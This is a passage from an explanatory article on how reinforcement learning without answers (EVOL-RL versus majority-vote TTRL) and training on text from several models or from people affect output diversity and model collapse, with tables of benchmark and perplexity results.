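where s̄ is its average embedding similarity to the other responses on the same side of the vote, and m is its similarity to the closest response of all. After rescaling, responses that agree with the majority get rewards between 0.5 and 1, and the rest get between −1 and −0.5. Novelty can therefore never make a minority answer score higher than a majority one. EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for token entropy and lets the probability of rare, well-rewarded responses grow faster.

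The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the questions of the 2024 AIME competition, without the answers, and then tested it on the 2024 and 2025 competitions:

| Training | 2024 pass@1 | 2024 pass@16 | 2025 pass@1 | 2025 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6% | 40.9% | 17.1% | 42.0% |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty reward | 17.7% | 35.6% | 15.9% | 37.4% |
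| EVOL-RL without the entropy bonus | 10.0% | 31.4% | 6.6% | 27.8% |

With TTRL, pass@1 and pass@16 on the 2024 questions are identical. This can only happen if the model solves each problem either every time or never, so extra attempts no longer helped on these questions. The example with methods A and B leads to the same result when only the majority answer survives.

EVOL-RL avoided this, but the novelty reward was responsible for only part of the difference. Removing it lowered pass@16 on the 2025 questions by 4.6 points, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it by 14.2. In a run trained on 500 other mathematics problems, the novelty reward mattered more on the 2024 questions, where removing it lowered the score by 16.2 points, compared with 4.7 for the bonus. The two seem to work best together. Each competition has only 30 problems, so small differences in these scores mean little.

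### Bringing in other sources

Another remedy is to let several models write the data. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the copies' output, then divided it among the copies for the next round.

A single model had the lowest average perplexity on human text for the first three rounds with OPT-125M and the first two with GPT-2. Over ten rounds, four models did best in both families. With a version of OPT nearly three times as large, the best number of models was 16. Replacing 10% of the generated text with human text helped the single model most, but splitting the data among several models still worked better in the long run.

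Each of the 16 models trained on only a sixteenth of the text, so it also had fewer chances to drift. Hodel and West found that the amount of data per model did not fully explain their results. However, they measured perplexity rather than the variety of the outputs, and the models in their main experiment generated text without random sampling.

Outside models can also help within a single round. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers to the same collection of questions from three sources: the model itself, four models including itself, and people. They then tested it on human answers to new questions:

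| Source of the answers | Perplexity on human answers | Variety of wording within an answer |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.33 | 75.1 |
| The model itself | 11.04 | 73.1 |
| Four models | 6.88 | 75.5 |
| People | 4.34 | 76.6 |

Training the model on its own answers made it worse at predicting human text and made its wording more repetitive, while training on a mixture of answers from four models avoided both problems. The test answers come from the same human-written collection as the human training data, which gives that data an advantage in the first column.

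Semantic diversity did not differ significantly, staying between 0.95 and 0.97 in all four cases. But Schaffelder and Gatt calculated it by comparing answers to different questions, so it mostly reflects variation between the questions.

Adding human text in every round can limit the damage without using another model. In a separate GPT-2 experiment by Srivastava, the model's perplexity on human text rose only 1.6-fold over nine rounds when 10% of the training text was human and the rest was sampled at top-p 0.95. With top-p 0.8 and no human text, it rose 43.5-fold. Human text may not account for the whole difference, because the runs also used different top-p values and the mixed run had more training steps.
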